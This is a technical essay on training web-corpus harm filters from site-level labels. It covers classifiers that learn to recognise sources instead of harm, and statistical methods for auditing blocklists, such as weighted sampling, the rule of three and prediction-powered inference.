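Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, tested several methods on bags that aren't random. When similar photographs from a standard ten-class set were grouped into bags of 16, the corrected-label method got 11% right, barely better than guessing. It got only 33% right with random bags, so the grouping isn't the only cause of the low accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results to the loss becoming negative, because the model can keep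 lowering it without learning anything useful. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had found the method competitive on random bags with two classes.

A simpler method called *proportion matching* averages the model's predictions over each bag and adjusts the model until the average is close to the known share. In the same tests, it was about 93% accurate with both kinds of bag, but accuracy fell to 60% for random bags of 128 and 73% for grouped bags of that size. Among the harder cases in a crawl, most websites have far more than 128 documents.

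A weakness of proportion matching is that mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, give an example in which half of the documents are harmful and matching the share leads to a cut-off of 0.62 when the best one is 0.5. This raises the balanced error only from 37.5% to 38.2%, but a model that recognises sources could do much worse. It could match a forum's 12% harm rate perfectly by giving every post a score of 12%, without learning anything about which posts are hateful.

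Kotzias and colleagues addressed this in 2015 with a method for inferring individual labels from group labels, which they used to find the positive and negative sentences in reviews. Their training objective penalises the model when its average score for a group differs from the group's label, as in proportion matching, and also when it gives different scores to similar items, even items from different groups. On Stormfront, the homeschooling posts would then get low scores, like similar posts on parenting sites, and the model would have to give other posts higher scores to match the forum's label. This only helps with harmless forum posts that have close counterparts elsewhere.

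Ma and colleagues match the average and also compare the predicted and actual shares of pairs, triples and larger sets of documents in a bag. When they grouped blood cells by patient, which is closer to grouping pages by website, their method classified 94% of cells correctly, compared with 77% for proportion matching and 38% for corrected labels. They used test scores to choose which version of each model to report, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

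The extra comparisons add very little for large sites. If 12 of a forum's 100 posts are hateful, 1.33% of pairs consist of two hateful posts, while a model that gave every post a score of 12% would predict 1.44%. With 1,200 hateful posts out of 10,000, the actual figure is 1.439%, almost impossible to distinguish from the predicted 1.44%.

Scott and Zhang's own method suits websites better, because it is designed for sources with different harm rates. It relies on the same condition as the mixture argument. It pairs high-harm sources with low-harm ones, treats each pair as a flagged and an unflagged mixture, and gives more weight to pairs whose harm rates differ more. In one experiment with census data, they gave bags different shares of positives and increased the bag size from 8 to 512. Their method's AUC stayed at 0.87, while an older method's fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Random bags lose information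 as they grow because their shares of positives all approach the corpus average, but bags with different underlying shares remain different.

For the running example, this means learning mostly from the forums. When two sources are the same size, the weight on the pair is proportional to the squared difference in their harm rates. A forum paired with an ordinary site would therefore get about 620 times the weight of a platform paired with an ordinary site, although the platforms have more harmful documents in total.

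### When harmless forum posts are different

All the arguments that training on source labels ranks documents correctly assume that harmful documents look alike across sources. This assumption can fail if, for example, the flagged forums have hate speech but no scams. Scams would then appear only in unflagged sources, and a classifier trained on source labels would rank them as less harmful than ordinary harmless pages.

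The assumption about harmless documents is at least as doubtful, since people on a hateful forum also write about its members, its meetings and its quarrels with other sites. These posts are harmless by the chosen definition, but they are rare elsewhere. They are therefore much more likely to be mislabeled than a recipe or a football report, so the noise is not class-conditional. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies this more general problem, in which the chance of a wrong label can depend on the document.

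Suppose 30% of the forums' harmless posts are about forum life, and 1 in 10,000 harmless documents elsewhere is similar. Such posts make up 26.4% of flagged documents and about 0.01% of unflagged ones, so their R is about 2,600, compared with 72.5 for hateful posts. A classifier that estimated R perfectly would rank all of the roughly 27,400 posts about forum life above every hateful post, so a developer who removed the 27,000 highest-scoring documents would remove no harmful ones.

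The problem would barely lower the true AUC. If the classifier ranked everything else correctly, its true AUC would be 0.997, because the posts about forum life are only 0.3% of all harmless documents. Its AUC against source labels would be 0.69, which is above the limit of 0.56, so the developer could at least tell that something was wrong.

Knowing the forums' harm rate wouldn't solve this by itself. Posts about forum life make up 26.4% of the forums' documents, so a model could give each of them a score of about 45% and every other post zero. Its average for the forums would be exactly 12%, but it would miss every hateful post. The model would underestimate the platforms' harm rate, because hateful comments appear there too and posts about forum life hardly do. But that rate is only 0.5%, so the error would add very little to the training loss unless the developer gave those sources extra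 weight.

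## When a classifier learns to recognise the source

Besides posts about forum life, clues to a document's source include the site's name, its regular authors, scraps of menu text, slang and favourite topics. Training on source labels rewards a classifier for using these clues whenever they predict the label better than harm does, as they do in the running example.

Page layout can be enough for a classifier to recognise a source. Abdali, Gurav and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots*, collected 50,000 news pages from more than 500 websites and gave each page its site's label. Using only the HTML tags, which set out a page, their method reached an F1 score of 0.98 with labels for 5% of the pages. That is about five pages per site, so if they picked those pages at random, nearly every site had at least one labelled page. The tags contain none of an article's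 claims, so they can't show whether it is false. Abdali and colleagues note that the tags mainly capture features that all of a site's pages share.

### Testing news classifiers on unfamiliar outlets

Extracting the main text removes the tags, but the wording can still identify the source. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, published 713,534 articles from 194 news outlets, with ratings of the outlets that researchers could use in place of article labels. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, used this collection to train classifiers for unreliable news. They balanced the two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and ran three tests:

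- **Random split.** The same outlets supply both the training articles and the test articles.
- **Source-disjoint split.** No outlet appears in both. Zhou and colleagues repeated this with five random divisions of the outlets.
- **Permuted labels.** They shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that a label no longer had anything to do with reliability, and used the random split again.

The table gives the accuracy of a simple word-counting model and of RoBERTa, a neural language model.

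| Model and input | Random split | Source-disjoint split | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, title | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

Judging an article's reliability doesn't help a model predict permuted labels. Memorising the training articles helps little, because the test articles are different. To score much above 50%, a model has to recognise the outlet and recall its arbitrary label. Given the full text, RoBERTa predicted the permuted label correctly for 95.0% of articles, only two points below its score with the real labels.

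That result shows that RoBERTa can learn to recognise outlets, but it might have relied on this only when there was nothing else to learn. The source-disjoint split helps to show whether it also did so with real labels, because memorising outlets doesn't help to classify new ones. Accuracy fell by almost 17 points, so much of the original score depended on familiar outlets.

The results for titles are a little more encouraging. RoBERTa scored 11 points higher with real labels than with permuted ones, presumably because unreliable outlets share some habits, such as sensational headlines.

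The 80.4% is only a rough average, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points across the five divisions. The best run scored above 90% and the worst below 60%. Zhou and colleagues found that the outlets RoBERTa classified well were more similar to training outlets with the same label than the outlets it classified badly. However, they measured similarity using RoBERTa's own internal representation of the articles, which makes the finding partly circular. A model tends to classify an outlet correctly if it represents that outlet as similar to others with the right label.

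Even the source-disjoint score measures agreement with outlet labels. For example, the collection includes a *Daily Mail* report that the failed Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. Zhou and colleagues consider the article reliable and very similar to what the BBC published that day. But it inherits the label "unreliable" from the *Daily Mail*, so a classifier that classified it as reliable would be marked wrong.

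Suppose a third of the articles from unreliable outlets were unreliable, and none of the articles from reliable outlets were. A classifier that judged every article correctly would then match only 67% of the source labels, well below RoBERTa's 80.4%. A high source-disjoint score may therefore mean that the classifier recognises a type of outlet, such as a partisan tabloid, rather than misleading articles.

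### Why publishers can seem hard to identify

A later study seems to contradict these results. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) combined and cleaned six years of articles from the same news project to make misinfo-general, a collection of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. A classifier trained to name each article's publisher scored only 0.18, compared with 0.46 for predicting the publisher's reliability label. They conclude that recognising publishers can't entirely explain the performance on reliability. The reliability score also fell only modestly for unseen publishers, from 0.48 to 0.37.

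Both studies can be right, because their experiments differed. Verhoeven and colleagues masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves, and they removed text that a publisher repeated across articles. Zhou and colleagues describe no such cleaning. Verhoeven and colleagues also froze most of their language model during training, which left it less able to learn each publisher's quirks.

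Naming one of 488 publishers is also much harder than choosing between two labels. Suppose a classifier could only narrow an article's source down to ten similar tabloids. It would usually name the wrong one, but if nine of the ten were unreliable, it would usually get the label right. A classifier that is bad at identifying individual publishers could therefore still rely heavily on the type of publisher. A test with permuted labels would have been easier to compare with the results of Zhou and colleagues.

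Some of the other results in *Yesterday's News* do suggest memorisation. Training on ten times as many articles from a publisher nearly doubled the odds of classifying its other articles correctly. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the most prolific publisher of each type, the gap between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.10 to about 0.5, even though the training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles. The gap shrank again as they added a second and third publisher of each type. With one publisher per type, a classifier can get every training label right by recognising the publisher alone.

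Testing a classifier on unseen publishers can be easier if they closely resemble familiar ones. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept all right-leaning publishers out of the training data, the MCC fell from 0.56 on familiar kinds of publisher to 0.19 on right-leaning ones. A developer who expects new kinds of source should hold out whole kinds from training, not just individual sites.

A source-disjoint split also can't make a source unfamiliar to a large language model whose pretraining data discussed it. On a smaller sample, a DeepSeek reasoning model with no training on these labels scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the trained classifier. The DeepSeek model's written reasoning often mentioned publishers and people quoted in the article whose reputations it had already learned.

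### Defining hateful speech by community

*A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) argues that a community's way of speaking is a sound basis for defining hateful speech, whereas these studies treat recognition of the source as a mistake. Hand labels are unreliable: in one study the paper cites, people of different races agreed on only 33% of supposedly racist tweets. Keyword lists miss hatred expressed in ordinary words, such as calling a group of people "animals". Sociologists have also long held that groups are partly defined by how their members speak. Saleem and colleagues therefore define hateful speech as the discourse of communities that identify themselves as hateful towards a particular group. Nobody has to interpret individual comments, because the community each one comes from is already known.

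Under this definition, even a member's remark about the weather counts as hateful speech. Saleem and colleagues accept that some of the content is probably harmless chatter, and tolerate this noise to get a large training set. The noise could be severe, since human readers found only about 11% of Stormfront's sentences hateful.

The training comments came from three subreddits: CoonTown, which attacked Black people (about 351,000 comments), FatPeopleHate (1.58 million) and TheRedPill, chosen for its hostility to women (52,000). Random Reddit comments served as harmless examples. A simple classifier based on single words could tell each community's comments from the random ones with 79% to 81% accuracy.

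The classifier did about as well at separating each hateful community from a supportive one on the same subject. FatPeopleHate and a weight-loss group, for example, shared most of their characteristic words. So the classifier must have learned more than the topic, though what it learned could have been community slang as well as hatred.

Saleem and colleagues then tried the Reddit classifiers on other platforms. Accuracy was 74% to 82% on three Voat communities, 82% on an independent forum hostile to Black people, and 77% on another hostile to women. They report that their approach beat classifiers trained with keywords in every case, but on the forum hostile to women, one of the keyword classifiers had an accuracy of 79%.

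In all of these tests, comments were labelled only by source, so every comment from a hateful community counted as hateful and every comment from the comparison boards counted as harmless. The Voat communities also had the same names and themes as the Reddit ones, so some of the same people may have written in both. When Saleem and colleagues tested a classifier on a community that hated a different group, its accuracy was only 51% to 60%.

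The researchers read some of the classifier's errors for CoonTown. Most of the forum comments it had called harmless were harmless, including one about how to get round a ban, so they infer that the classifier is probably better than its score. However, they read only comments where the classifier disagreed with the source label. The mistake that matters most for over-removal is flagging a harmless comment from the forum, and the test counted that as a success, so nobody checked for it.

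They also report similar preliminary results with 1,000 harmless comments for every hateful one, but precision can't have been similar. In the balanced test for CoonTown, precision was 87% and recall 73%, which implies that the classifier flagged about 11% of the random comments. At that rate, its precision in the 1,000-to-1 test would be below 1%.

### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Counter-speech, which is speech that opposes hatred, can get the wrong label in two ways. It inherits a hateful forum's label when someone posts it there, and a classifier may flag it elsewhere because it quotes or discusses the forum's language. A classifier can make the same mistake with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves.

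Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, tried to reduce these errors. They began with 4.3 million posts from white supremacist sources, leaving out parts of Stormfront such as "Computer Talk" and "Opposing Views", where outsiders presumably argued with members. They then used a computer to sort the posts into 30 topics, read 20 posts from each (only 600 in total), and kept the six topics with the most white supremacist ideology. This removed much of the members' harmless talk.

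The classifier's harmless training examples were matched to the white supremacist posts by platform, topic and year. Anti-racist texts, which mention the same groups in a positive way, were also added as harmless examples. They raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.2% on 762 artificial test sentences that mention minorities without hatred, including counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. The classifier's average AUC on four other test sets fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.828.

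Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for pretraining data, including HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the result doesn't measure the filters' precision.

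The audit also provides no evidence that HateBERT was the worst of the filters. Among sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter had flagged, HateBERT flagged only 0.4%, while a list of sexual words flagged 99.3%. Stranisci and colleagues do cite earlier research in which harm detectors misread slurs that queer people had reclaimed.

### A filter that flagged most of the web

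The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 3,292 English pages that OSCAR had marked as adult. Their 3,420 harmless examples came from parts of the Pile that were not web crawls, such as Wikipedia, video subtitles and company emails. The classifier had an F1 score of 91% on test data of the same kind, but when they ran it on a gigabyte of OSCAR, it marked 65.4% of the text as harmful.

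A likely explanation is that the classifier had learned to distinguish crawled web pages from other text, since all its harmful examples were web pages and none of its harmless ones were. This may not be the whole explanation, because the paper's classifiers trained on hateful tweets flagged even more of OSCAR, about 75% to 79%, although their training data contained no web pages.

Jansen and colleagues got more plausible results when they trained a language model only on adult pages and flagged the documents it predicted well, which made up 0.5% to 1.0% of the sample. But the language model's F1 scores of 94% to 99% are no more trustworthy than the classifier's 91%, because the harmless test documents again came from the Pile.

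Filters can respond to style even when their training labels don't come from sources. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) studied three classifiers trained on a language model's judgements of educational quality. They had another model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers gave the new versions higher scores, and 5% to 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted.

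A developer could use the same method on a harm classifier by rewriting forum posts in plain prose, without the slang. If the scores of hateful posts fell sharply, the classifier was probably relying on the forum's style. The developer would have to check that the rewriting hadn't also softened the hatred.

A filter can improve the final model without having learned what its label describes. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), quality classifiers improve models, but not by making the training data more like the high-quality examples used to train the classifiers.

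### Checks and partial cures

Running a classifier on a random sample of the corpus, as Jansen and colleagues did, quickly shows whether it flags far too much. Another easy check is to train a simple word-counting model and look at the words it relies on most. Zhou and colleagues did this for r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts labelled by source. The top words included "psbattle" and "colorized", which look like title conventions of particular subreddits. The simple model was also slightly more accurate than a published neural one.

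Permuting the source labels and retraining the classifier is another test that doesn't require reading the documents. If the score stays close to the original, recognising sources is enough to explain it. A low score is only partly reassuring, since the classifier may still recognise types of source. Source-disjoint splits are worth repeating several times, because a single split could have given Zhou and colleagues an accuracy above 90% or below 60%.

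A test set with document labels measures harm directly, especially if it includes harmful and harmless documents from the same source. In the running example, a perfect detector of flagged sources has a true AUC of 0.71 across the whole corpus. Within the forums, it gives every post the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Yoder and colleagues used such test sets, in which people had judged posts from the same platforms.

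Labelling individual documents doesn't remove every shortcut, though. In FakeNewsNet, which labels articles using fact-checkers' verdicts, the words most typical of unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact-checkers' choice of stories.

To make a classifier rely less on recognising the source, a developer can train on more sources of each kind, match the harmless examples to the harmful ones, and mask names, addresses and repeated text. Masking can't remove slang or favourite topics without damaging the text, and Verhoeven and colleagues still found bylines and donation requests after cleaning. Zhou and colleagues tried training a model to reduce the differences between sites, but their preliminary results were not significantly better.

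Adding hand-labelled documents to the training data can also help. Yoder and colleagues combined their source labels with about 11,500 hand-labelled posts, counting each post five times. On three hand-labelled test sets, the average AUC was 0.83 with source labels alone, 0.81 with hand labels alone and 0.86 with both. On quotes from offline propaganda, which the training data did not include, the scores were 0.85, 0.69 and 0.89, in the same order. But an earlier classifier trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled tweets also scored 0.89 on the propaganda. A small set of well-chosen document labels can therefore sometimes do as well without source labels.

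## Measuring harm rates with a sample of judged documents

An auditor can narrow the possible range of precision and recall considerably by reading a few hundred documents. In the running example, the group totals alone are consistent with any precision from 0% to 28.4% and any recall from 0% to 100%. Suppose the auditor reads 200 random documents from the flagged forums and finds 24 harmful ones. The estimated precision is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. (If many auditors did the same, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.) This interval corresponds to roughly 8,200 to 17,200 harmful documents in the flagged forums. Dividing by the known total of 28,380 harmful documents gives a recall between 29% and 61%.

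### The two-phase design

Epidemiologists call this a *two-phase design*. *Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* describes how researchers first collect cheap information about a large group of people, then choose some of them for a detailed and expensive examination. They may oversample the rarest categories, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Wakefield and Haneuse (2008) proposed the design to overcome ecological bias, the error behind the ecological fallacy.

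Haneuse, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for monitoring and evaluation of resource-limited national antiretroviral therapy programs*, used the records of about 82,900 HIV patients in Malawi to compare the odds that patients at private and public clinics would die, stop treatment or lose contact within six months. For patients who registered in 2005, the full records gave an odds ratio of 0.31, so private patients did much better. A regression on clinic totals and averages gave 1.08, which would suggest that private patients had no advantage.

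A two-phase sample of 5,000 patients, chosen by outcome and type of clinic, again gave an estimate of 0.31, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.50. A sample of the same size chosen only by outcome gave 0.39, with an interval of 0.13 to 1.14, which was too wide to rule out the possibility of no difference. Private clinics had only 2.9% of the patients, so the two-phase sample included all 302 of their patients who had a bad outcome.

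The total numbers of patients by year, outcome and type of clinic are still enough to calculate an unadjusted odds ratio for 2005, which is also 0.31. The regression apparently went wrong because it adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness using clinic averages.

An auditor can easily find each document's source, whether the source is flagged, and perhaps a classifier's score, but reading the documents takes more work. The auditor's task is harder than that of Haneuse and colleagues, who knew every patient's outcome in advance and could select patients with bad outcomes. Nobody knows in advance which documents are harmful, so the auditor can only read more from the groups where harm seems likely. Group data can still help with that choice. *Alleviating Linear Ecological Bias and Optimal Design with Subsample Data* (Glynn, Wakefield and colleagues, 2005) estimated the effect of a college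 degree on wages and found that a subsample chosen with the help of group data gave good precision from a fraction of the observations.

### Choosing and weighting the sample

The procedure for a blocklist has five steps:

1. Divide the sources into groups by whether they are flagged, how large they are and how suspicious they seem.
2. Decide how many documents to read from each group, and pick them at random.
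3. Have people judge the documents without seeing where they came from.
4. Give each document a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection. A document with a 1 in 200 chance represents 200 documents.
5. Add up the weights of the harmful documents to estimate how many there are in each group, then calculate precision and recall.

The table shows one possible result for the running example.

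| Group | Documents | Read | Weight | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged forums | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 60 | 12,000 |
| Large mixed platforms | 3,000,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 15,000 |
| Other sites | 6,900,000 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated precision is 12%, with an interval of about 9% to 15%. Estimated recall is 12,000 ÷ 27,000, or 44%, close to the true 42%. An auditor who forgot the weights would report a recall of 80%, because 60 of the 75 harmful documents came from the forums.

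The third step matters more than usual here, because a reader who sees the name of a notorious forum may judge its posts more harshly, and the document labels would then partly repeat the source label. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of 26 million Slovak web pages, a native speaker judged 358 documents in random order without seeing their web addresses. Most came from groups that an AI agent or a simpler method had flagged as defective, and 40 were random pages from the rest of the corpus, for comparison.

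To estimate the total number of harmful documents, the most efficient plan is to read from each group in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its harm rate. In the running example, the auditor would do 62% of the reading on the platforms, 29% on the other sites and 10% on the forums, and would need less than half as many documents as with a simple random sample of the corpus. An auditor mainly interested in precision would read more from the forums.

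This plan requires a guess at the harm rates. An auditor who wrongly assumed that the other sites were perfectly clean would read nothing from them and never discover the mistake. Groups that seem clean can also cause most of the uncertainty. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimated the share of faulty reference answers in a test of database queries by checking all 73 suspect questions and a sample of the others. The interval was 12.2% to 22.8%, and three-quarters of the variance came from a group of questions that nobody had examined before.

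### When the sample contains no harmful documents

The usual formula gives an interval of about 31% to 58% for recall in the example. This is too narrow because the formula treats the estimate of zero for the other sites as exact. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one. It has the same problem because redrawing from 3,000 harmless pages never produces a harmful one.

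The right calculation finds the highest harm rate at which a count of zero would not be very surprising. If a share p of pages is harmful, the chance that n random pages are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, often called the *rule of three*. For 3,000 pages, the upper limit is about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That still allows about 6,900 harmful pages among the 6.9 million, which is five times the true number and more than half the number in the forums.

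A cautious auditor can bound recall by combining the extremes. Recall would be 23% with the lowest plausible figure for the forums and the highest for everything else, and 64% with the opposite extremes. All three groups are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

Finding no harmful pages is also the most likely result. At the true rate of 0.02%, the auditor expects 0.6 harmful pages in 3,000 and has a 55% chance of finding none. To estimate the rate to within about a quarter of its value, the auditor would need to find around 60 harmful pages, which would take reading about 300,000. Finding none still puts an upper limit on the rate. If an auditor had read 3,000 of the documents that the models rejected in *Beyond the pale* and found them all harmless, that would have put an upper limit of about 200 on the number of harmful documents the models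 missed in the paper's sample.

The rule of three assumes that the auditor draws pages independently from the whole group. Picking 150 sites at random and reading 20 pages from each would also give 3,000 pages, but if all the harm were on 1 in 200 sites, the auditor would have a 47% chance of picking none of those sites. The rule then applies to the number of sites, so if the auditor finds no harm, up to 2% of sites could still be harmful.

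Human error also becomes serious when harm is this rare. A reader who wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless pages as harmful would report a harm rate of about 0.12% for the other sites, six times the true rate. It is therefore worth having a second reader check every page that the first marks as harmful.

### Letting a classifier choose what to read

A classifier can steer the sample towards documents that are likely to be harmful without biasing the estimate, provided that every document has a known chance of selection above zero. The weights then correct for the uneven selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection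 is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, so even the items that look safest can be selected. Across three policies, the share of violating items was 6 to 11 times as high in these samples as in samples chosen by views alone.

Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise, but it remains valid. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which sorts items into groups by an unreliable confidence score, attributes this validity to the random sampling within each group and the weighting. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

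Relying too heavily on the scores also makes the estimate less precise. In the same simulation, using the scores narrowed the interval by 46%, but raising them to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the highest-scoring items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. The few low-scoring items in the sample then have very large weights, so a single harmful one can change the estimate substantially.

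The running example has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful pages and 1% of harmless ones. On the other sites it would flag about 70,200 pages, including 1,242 of the 1,380 harmful ones. The auditor reads 1,500 flagged pages and 1,500 of the rest. About 27 of the 1,500 flagged pages should be harmful, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. A random sample of 3,000 pages would probably have contained one harmful page or none.

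But each of the other 1,500 pages represents about 4,550 pages. There is a 97% chance that none of them is harmful, and the estimate will then be around 1,240. If one is harmful, the estimate jumps to about 5,800. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that the possible results average out to the right answer. Even if all 1,500 pages are harmless, the harm rate among the 6.8 million pages that the classifier passed could still be 0.2%, or about 13,600 harmful pages. The classifier helps the auditor count the kind of harm it recognises, but the auditor can only put a tighter upper limit on other harm by reading more of the pages it passed.

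Auditors can also adjust the sample as they go. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use earlier human judgements to predict where a person's answer is hardest to guess, and send more of those items to people. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, theirs remain valid if the auditor checks them continually and stops once they are narrow enough. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method reached a target width with about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. That is a useful saving, but preferences between chatbot answers are split far more evenly than harmful and harmless documents on ordinary websites.

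### Estimates for small sources

Deciding whether to block a site requires an estimate of that site's harm rate, and most sites are too small for a reliable one. Suppose 10,000 small sites all had a harm rate of 0.5%, and an auditor read 20 pages from each. About 950 sites would have at least one harmful page in their sample, and so an apparent harm rate of 5% or more. The rest would appear to have no harmful pages, and the differences would be due entirely to chance.

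*Partial pooling* reduces such errors by combining each site's own pages with what is known about similar sites. The auditor expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, a distribution of plausible harm rates before reading anything from the site. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters that act like counts of harmful and harmless documents already read. Beta(0.5, 99.5) is equivalent to having read 100 documents and found half a harmful one, an average rate of 0.5%. If k of n pages from the site are harmful, the new estimate is:

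(0.5 + k) ÷ (100 + n)

With 3 harmful pages in 20, the estimate is 3.5 ÷ 120, or 2.9%, instead of 15%. With none in 20, it is 0.4% instead of zero. The prior matters less as the auditor reads more pages. If 300 pages in 2,000 were harmful, which is also 15%, the estimate would be 14.3%.

The prior gives a misleading estimate when the site is unlike those the prior was based on. If the 20 pages came from a new hateful forum, 2.9% would be far too low. Someone who knew this could use a prior based on other hateful forums, such as Beta(12, 88), and get 12.5%. Otherwise, they could combine the two priors. Suppose 5% of small sites resemble the forums and the first prior fits the rest. Three harmful pages in 20 are about 170 times as likely on a forum-like site, so the site is probably one of these, and the combined estimate is about 11.5%. With no harmful pages in 20, the combined estimate is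 only 0.5%.

This difference can change whether a developer blocks the site. A developer willing to lose 20 harmless documents for each harmful one removed would block sources with a harm rate above 4.8%. Given the same 20 pages, they would keep the site under the first prior but block it under the combined one. When the choice of prior changes the decision, reading another 50 pages is better than arguing about the prior.

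### Correcting a machine judge

Language models can judge far more pages than people can, but when harm is rare, their false alarms far outnumber the harmful pages they catch. The table shows the results of running the earlier classifier, which catches 90% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, on the whole running example.

| Group | True harm rate | Share flagged by the model | Harmful documents | Documents flagged by the model |
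|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged forums | 12% | 11.7% | 12,000 | 11,680 |
| Large mixed platforms | 0.5% | 1.4% | 15,000 | 43,350 |
| Other sites | 0.02% | 1.02% | 1,380 | 70,228 |

The model's estimate of the harm rate is almost exactly right for the forums but about fifty times too high for the other sites. An auditor who used its judgements without correcting them would put the blocklist's recall at 9%, when it is 42%.

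The standard correction is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. If the model flags a share q of documents, its sensitivity (another word for recall) is r, and its false-positive rate is f, then:

harm rate = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the other sites this gives (1.0178% − 1%) ÷ 0.89, or 0.02%, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the auditor believed that f was 0.98%, the estimate would be 0.042%, more than double the true rate. If they believed it was 1.02%, the estimate would be negative.

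Measuring f to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 950,000 human-labeled harmless pages. Without any model, people could estimate the harm rate itself to roughly the same margin by reading about 19,000 random pages. The correction is therefore useless for the other sites, but it works well for the forums, where an error of 0.02 percentage points in f hardly matters.

The error rates also have to be measured on documents similar to the ones being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well language models judge exam answers, using a score equal to r − f, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Error rates measured on forum posts could be just as misleading for newspaper comments or shop pages. Fiedler recommends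 checking the score before trusting a correction, because a low score makes the estimate unstable. When harm is rare, even a high score, such as the 0.89 of the judge in the running example, is not enough.

A single correction applied to the whole corpus also can't fix a comparison between groups, because it multiplies every group's count by the same number. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an automated search of 19,405 research papers for predictive models that use legally regulated data. People checked 1,000 of the records without seeing the automated labels, and the researchers then multiplied one of their main counts by 0.415. This is reasonable for a total, but in the running example it would correct the number of harmful documents and leave recall at 9%.

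### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating r and f. The auditor has the model label every document and has people label a random sample. They subtract the human rate from the model's rate in that sample, then subtract this difference from the model's rate for all documents. For the other sites, the model flags 1.018% of documents and the difference averages 0.998 percentage points, so the estimate averages 0.02%. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model is, as long as the human sample is random.

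It isn't always precise, though. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the machine part by a number chosen to minimise the variance, so a model that adds little information has little influence on the estimate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give variance formulas for both versions and prove that even the plain one has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. The table uses their formulas to show how many human labels each version would need in the running example, compared with using human labels alone. It assumes the model has labelled every document.

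| Group | Harm rate | Plain version | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged forums | 12% | 0.20 times | 0.19 times |
| Large mixed platforms | 0.5% | 2.1 times | 0.72 times |
| Other sites | 0.02% | 50 times | 0.98 times |

For the forums, both versions reduce the reading by about 80%. For the other sites, the plain version is far worse than ignoring the model, and PPI++ reduces the reading by only 2%. The model's false alarms there outnumber the harmful pages by fifty to one, so very few of the pages it flags are harmful.

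An auditor can make much better use of the same model by having people read more of the pages it flagged, then weighting those pages to correct for the oversampling. A random sample of 3,000 pages from the other sites includes only about 30 flagged pages, and these contain nearly all the harm. Gao and colleagues combine this kind of selection with machine labels for every item. Keeping the model's probabilities also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that reducing them to yes-or-no answers can affect how much precision an auditor gets from the same human labels.

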